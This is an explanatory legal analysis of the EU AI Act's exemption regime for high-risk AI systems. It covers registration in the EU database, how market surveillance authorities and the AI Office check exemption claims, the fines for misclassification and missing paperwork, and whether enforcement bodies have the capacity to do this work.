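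Article 111(2) covers only high-risk systems, so whether exempt systems already on the market must be registered depends on Article 49(2). That provision requires registration before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a system available in the EU. A provider that did this before the duty began can no longer register beforehand, and Article 49 does not require it to register afterwards. It would also be odd if an exempt system had to be registered when an unchanged high-risk system did not.

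If this is right, many exempt tools now in use will never appear in the database. Someone who looks up a product in 2028 and finds no entry will not know whether the provider broke the law, sold the product before the deadline or decided that Annex III did not cover it.

The Act is less clear about older tools used by public authorities. Suppose a city has used the same software to sort benefit claims since 2025. If the software is high-risk, its provider must meet the high-risk requirements by August 2030. If the provider believes the software is exempt, the Act does not specify whether the provider must write an assessment and register by then. Doing both would be wise, because the provider would otherwise have no record of why it had not met those requirements.

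Critics of the delay worry that providers will rush to sell systems before the rules begin. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes the MEP Lagodinsky, who warned of an incentive to market the riskier systems early because they carry the most obligations. Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar point about saving compliance costs. Registration alone is too small a burden to cause a rush. The incentive is stronger for a provider with a doubtful exemption claim, because selling early would spare it the database entry. It would also avoid the high-risk requirements, unless it sells to public authorities or redesigns the system.

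### Whether the database is running

The database is not yet in operation. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. That timing would fit a registration duty that starts in December 2027, but it is hard to reconcile with one that started in August 2026, because providers would have had no working register. Article 71, which requires the Commission to set up the database, is also outside the postponed sections, so the Commission is arguably late in doing so.

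A prototype of the database is online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page describes it as "the official database" under Article 71 but also carries the label "POC", for proof of concept. In late August 2026 the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 entries, many of them plainly test data. One entry, from a provider called "High Risk Test CY", listed the system's input as "TESTING DATA". A medical diagnostics tool appeared under employment, and a self-driving vehicle system appeared under essential services.

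The European Commission's *Providers* page listed 18 organisations. One organisation's website link led to Google, and others led to national authorities in Spain and Malta. Officials in several countries may have been testing the forms. The entries are not evidence of how many companies will claim the exemption or how fully they will describe their systems.

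## How authorities check a claim and what a wrong one costs

National market surveillance authorities check most exemption claims. The European Commission's AI Office checks the rest and has wider powers to fine. Article 80 sets out the procedure (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* page), and the AI Omnibus did not amend it. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities will have no exemption claims to evaluate until Article 6 starts to apply in December 2027. There are no decided cases yet, so several questions of interpretation remain open.

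### What can prompt a check

The provider of the benefits software described earlier registers it as a preparatory tool, although it influences which claims a city refuses. An authority could discover this on its own, because Article 80(8) allows it to make "appropriate checks" using the EU database without prior suspicion. It could sample entries at random or look for purposes that do not fit the condition cited.

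A complaint could also prompt a check. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to the authority, even if the infringement did not affect them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision. A refused claimant who does not know the city used AI will not complain. More likely complainants are a caseworker who uses the tool, a campaign group, or a competitor that paid for full compliance. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, so a buyer might also notice a problem.

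The third source is a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Article 77 originally let these bodies request documents directly from companies, but only about high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus removed that limit, so the article now appears to cover the written assessment of an exempt system too. But the body must now send its request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the file from the provider if necessary. An equality body looking into the city's refusals could therefore read the provider's reasons, although the claimants cannot. If the file is not enough, Article 77(3) lets the body ask for technical tests, but only of a "high-risk" system, and the provider would dispute that label.

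### The request for the written assessment

Under Article 6(4), a national authority can request the assessment without giving reasons or suspecting anything. The article sets no deadline for the reply. Requesting the assessment takes less work than any other check, and the authority can do it before it commits staff to an evaluation. A missing or evasive assessment could itself justify that evaluation.

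The assessment does not have to include test results, so the authority may also need to examine the software. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on market surveillance, lets authorities demand technical information, inspect premises, and buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. The AI Act also gives them access to training data and source code, but only for high-risk systems. A provider that claims the exemption could refuse that access until the authority has decided whether the system is high-risk.

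Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request is a separate breach under Article 99(5). A provider that writes its assessment after the request arrives and backdates it risks a fine on this ground even if the exemption is correct. Article 99(5) less clearly covers a provider that sends nothing, since that provider has supplied no information.

### From evaluation to order

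Article 80 then sets out the following steps:

1. An authority with "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk must evaluate its classification.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action within a set period.
3. If use of the system extends beyond its own country, it must inform the Commission and the other member states of its findings and of what it has ordered.
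4. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
5. If the provider does not act in time, it faces a fine, and the authority must restrict the system.

Article 80 requires authorities to base their evaluation on the four conditions and on the Commission's guidelines. This gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests.

Article 80 sets no deadline for the evaluation and no limit on how long the authority can give the provider to comply. By contrast, Article 79, the procedure for AI systems that present a risk, allows at most 15 working days for corrective action. A provider that has never run a risk management process or tested for bias would probably need months. Article 80 does not automatically suspend sales in the meantime, so the city could continue to use the software unless the authority orders otherwise. It also does not require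 the city to reopen the claims it has already refused.

If a Portuguese authority reclassifies a Lithuanian company's AI system as high-risk, the company must correct it everywhere in the EU. If the company refuses, the Portuguese authority takes the measures summarised on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, which include provisionally banning the system from the Portuguese market. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and authorities in the other member states must also take appropriate measures. If someone does, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified.

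### Deliberate evasion and honest mistakes

Under Article 80(7), a provider that misclassifies its system faces a fine only if the authority establishes that it did so "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. The European Commission repeats this condition in its draft guidelines without explaining how to prove it.

Direct evidence of the provider's purpose would be an internal email, or an earlier draft that concluded the system was high-risk, but authorities will more often have to infer it. A provider that advertises "find fraudulent claimants" and registers "document sorting" would struggle to claim a misunderstanding. One that misjudged a borderline feature while following one of the Commission's examples would have a good defence. A reasoned written assessment dated before the launch is evidence of good faith, even if its conclusion is wrong.

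A provider that makes an honest mistake receives an order to comply, and Article 80 provides for no fine if it complies in time. It must still pay the compliance costs it had avoided, but these are no higher than if it had classified the system correctly at the start. For a provider that is genuinely unsure, it is therefore often cheaper to claim the exemption and comply later if challenged.

Authorities can arguably fine honest mistakes too. A misclassified system was high-risk from the start, so its provider was also breaching Article 16, which lists the duties of high-risk providers. Article 99(4) allows fines for that breach without requiring intent, and Article 99(7) lists the "intentional or negligent character" of an infringement as one factor in deciding whether to fine and how much. But if authorities could fine every misclassification, the circumvention condition in Article 80(7)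 would have almost no effect. The narrower reading, that they can fine a misclassification only if the provider meant to circumvent the rules, is therefore more persuasive, though a court could decide otherwise. Carelessness is the hardest case, because a provider that never read the guidelines was negligent but may not have intended to evade anything.

### Missing paperwork and the penalty gap

Providers can also break the rules by failing to write the assessment or register the system. The penalties for these breaches are much less certain than those for deliberate misclassification.

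Article 99(4) in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine applies only to breaches of listed provisions, and neither Article 6(4) nor Article 49(2) is on the list. Article 16 is listed, but it covers providers of high-risk systems and refers only to registration under Article 49(1), the rule for those systems. A provider whose system is genuinely exempt therefore seems not to face this fine, even if it wrote no assessment and never registered.

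These breaches fall under Article 99(1), which requires each member state to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but they can be warnings or non-monetary measures, and the Act sets no amount. The same omission could lead to a substantial fine in one country and a warning in another. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement are now a greater challenge to the single market than differences in national rules.

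An authority can order a provider to register, because Article 83 lists a missing database entry among the formal defects that a provider must correct. But if the provider ignores the order, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system under that article only if the system is high-risk.

A light penalty is reasonable where the exemption is correct, since the missing paperwork harms nobody directly. If the exemption is wrong, the authority can also treat the missing registration as a breach of Article 49(1), which is subject to fines under Article 99(4). But the authority first has to find the system, which is harder when it isn't registered. A provider with a weak claim therefore benefits from not registering, and in some countries perhaps risks little by it. The legislators could have closed this gap in 2026, when they added two duties under Article 25 to the list in Article 99(4),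 but they left out Articles 6(4) and 49(2).

### Providers under the AI Office

The gap does not exist for providers that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75c(4), which the AI Omnibus introduced, the AI Office can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for infringing "any applicable provision", including provisions not on the list. It can therefore fine these providers for a missing assessment or a missing registration.

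Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

- **Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model.** The same company, or companies in the same group, must have developed both the model and the system. National authorities keep systems tied to regulated products, critical infrastructure systems, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.
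- **Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.** These are services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

The AI Office supervises a company that trains its own language model and uses it to build a tool for sorting job applications, while a national authority supervises a start-up that builds an identical tool on the same model. If neither registers its tool, the first company risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, and the start-up's penalty depends on national law.

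The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. A national authority that suspects one of these providers can also ask it to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months, saying whether it intends to do so and, if not, why. The AI Office can then inspect premises, order access to the system and make a company's promises to comply legally binding. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions. Providers must answer its requests for information only when it makes them by formal decision.

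The table shows the maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion. Because 3% of that turnover is €30 million, which is higher than the fixed limit of €15 million, the maximum is €30 million. For false information, the limits are 1% and €7.5 million, so the maximum is €10 million.

| Breach | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| No written assessment | Set by national law | €30 million |
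| Exempt system not registered | Set by national law | €30 million |
| Misclassification meant to circumvent the rules | €30 million | €30 million |
| Honest misclassification, corrected in time | Probably no fine | Up to €30 million on the wording of Article 75c(4), but Article 80 may rule this out |
| Failure to obey an order to comply | €30 million | €30 million, plus up to about €137,000 a day |
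| False or misleading reply to a request | €10 million | €10 million |

The €30 million fine for misclassification is based on the assumption that misclassification breaches Article 16, because Article 80(7) refers to Article 99 without naming a paragraph. Actual fines may be far lower, as authorities must consider the harm done, the provider's cooperation and any costs it avoided.

The lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for deliberate misclassification. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a city that builds its own benefits software and wrongly exempts it might not be fined.

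### Checks that come after sale

Critics of self-assessment object that an authority intervenes only after the system is in use. In the benefits example, the city may have refused hundreds of claims before anyone requests the file, and an order to the provider does not get those claimants paid.

EU product law generally works this way. The prior notification Parliament proposed would not have prevented the harm, because providers could have started selling at once. But late checks are a bigger problem when the exemption is wrong, because an exempt provider need not keep logs and the authority may be unable to establish which claims the software affected.

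### Whether authorities have the capacity

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and several missed the deadline. Germany's implementing law, which names the competent authorities and provides for fines, took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). It gives the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, a central role. The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, welcomed this in its *KI-MIG* statement but called for capable authorities to be built up quickly. Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor on 6 August 2026, so it had no national route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

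The most often quoted staff figure, 36, is the size of the Commission unit that evaluates frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It is of little use for judging how exemption claims will be checked, because it excludes the national authorities that will check most of them. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) notes criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Omnibus says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", without giving a number. The Commission must report on the resources of national authorities by August 2028, eight months after the exemption rules begin to apply.

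The authorities still have a year to prepare, and reading an assessment takes far less expertise than evaluating a frontier model. Even a small authority could request a sample of assessments each year, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. AI Founders expects enforcement to rely on complaints for now, and wrongly exempt systems will probably produce few.

### Claims to be outside Annex III

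The three duties in Article 6(4) apply only to systems "referred to in Annex III", so a provider can avoid them all by claiming that its system has no use listed there. This gap is an inference from the Act's wording.

Article 80 does not seem to apply either, because it covers systems that the provider classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)". The provider of the benefits software might argue that the software only manages documents and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. If an authority disagreed, it could not ask for a written assessment, because the provider does not have to write one, and it would have to rely on its general powers.

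Under Article 79, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79* page, an authority must evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, whatever classification the provider chose. Evidence that the classification is wrong does not by itself trigger this duty.

Claiming to be outside Annex III may also be riskier for the provider if an authority investigates. If Article 80 does not apply, neither does its condition that the provider meant to circumvent the rules. The authority could then fine the provider under Article 99(4) for breaching Article 16, even for an honest mistake, and the provider would have no dated assessment showing that it had considered the question. A cautious provider in a borderline case would do better to accept that Annex III applies, write the assessment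 and register. A provider that expects never to be investigated does not have this reason to register, and if it doesn't, the authority has no database entry from which to start.
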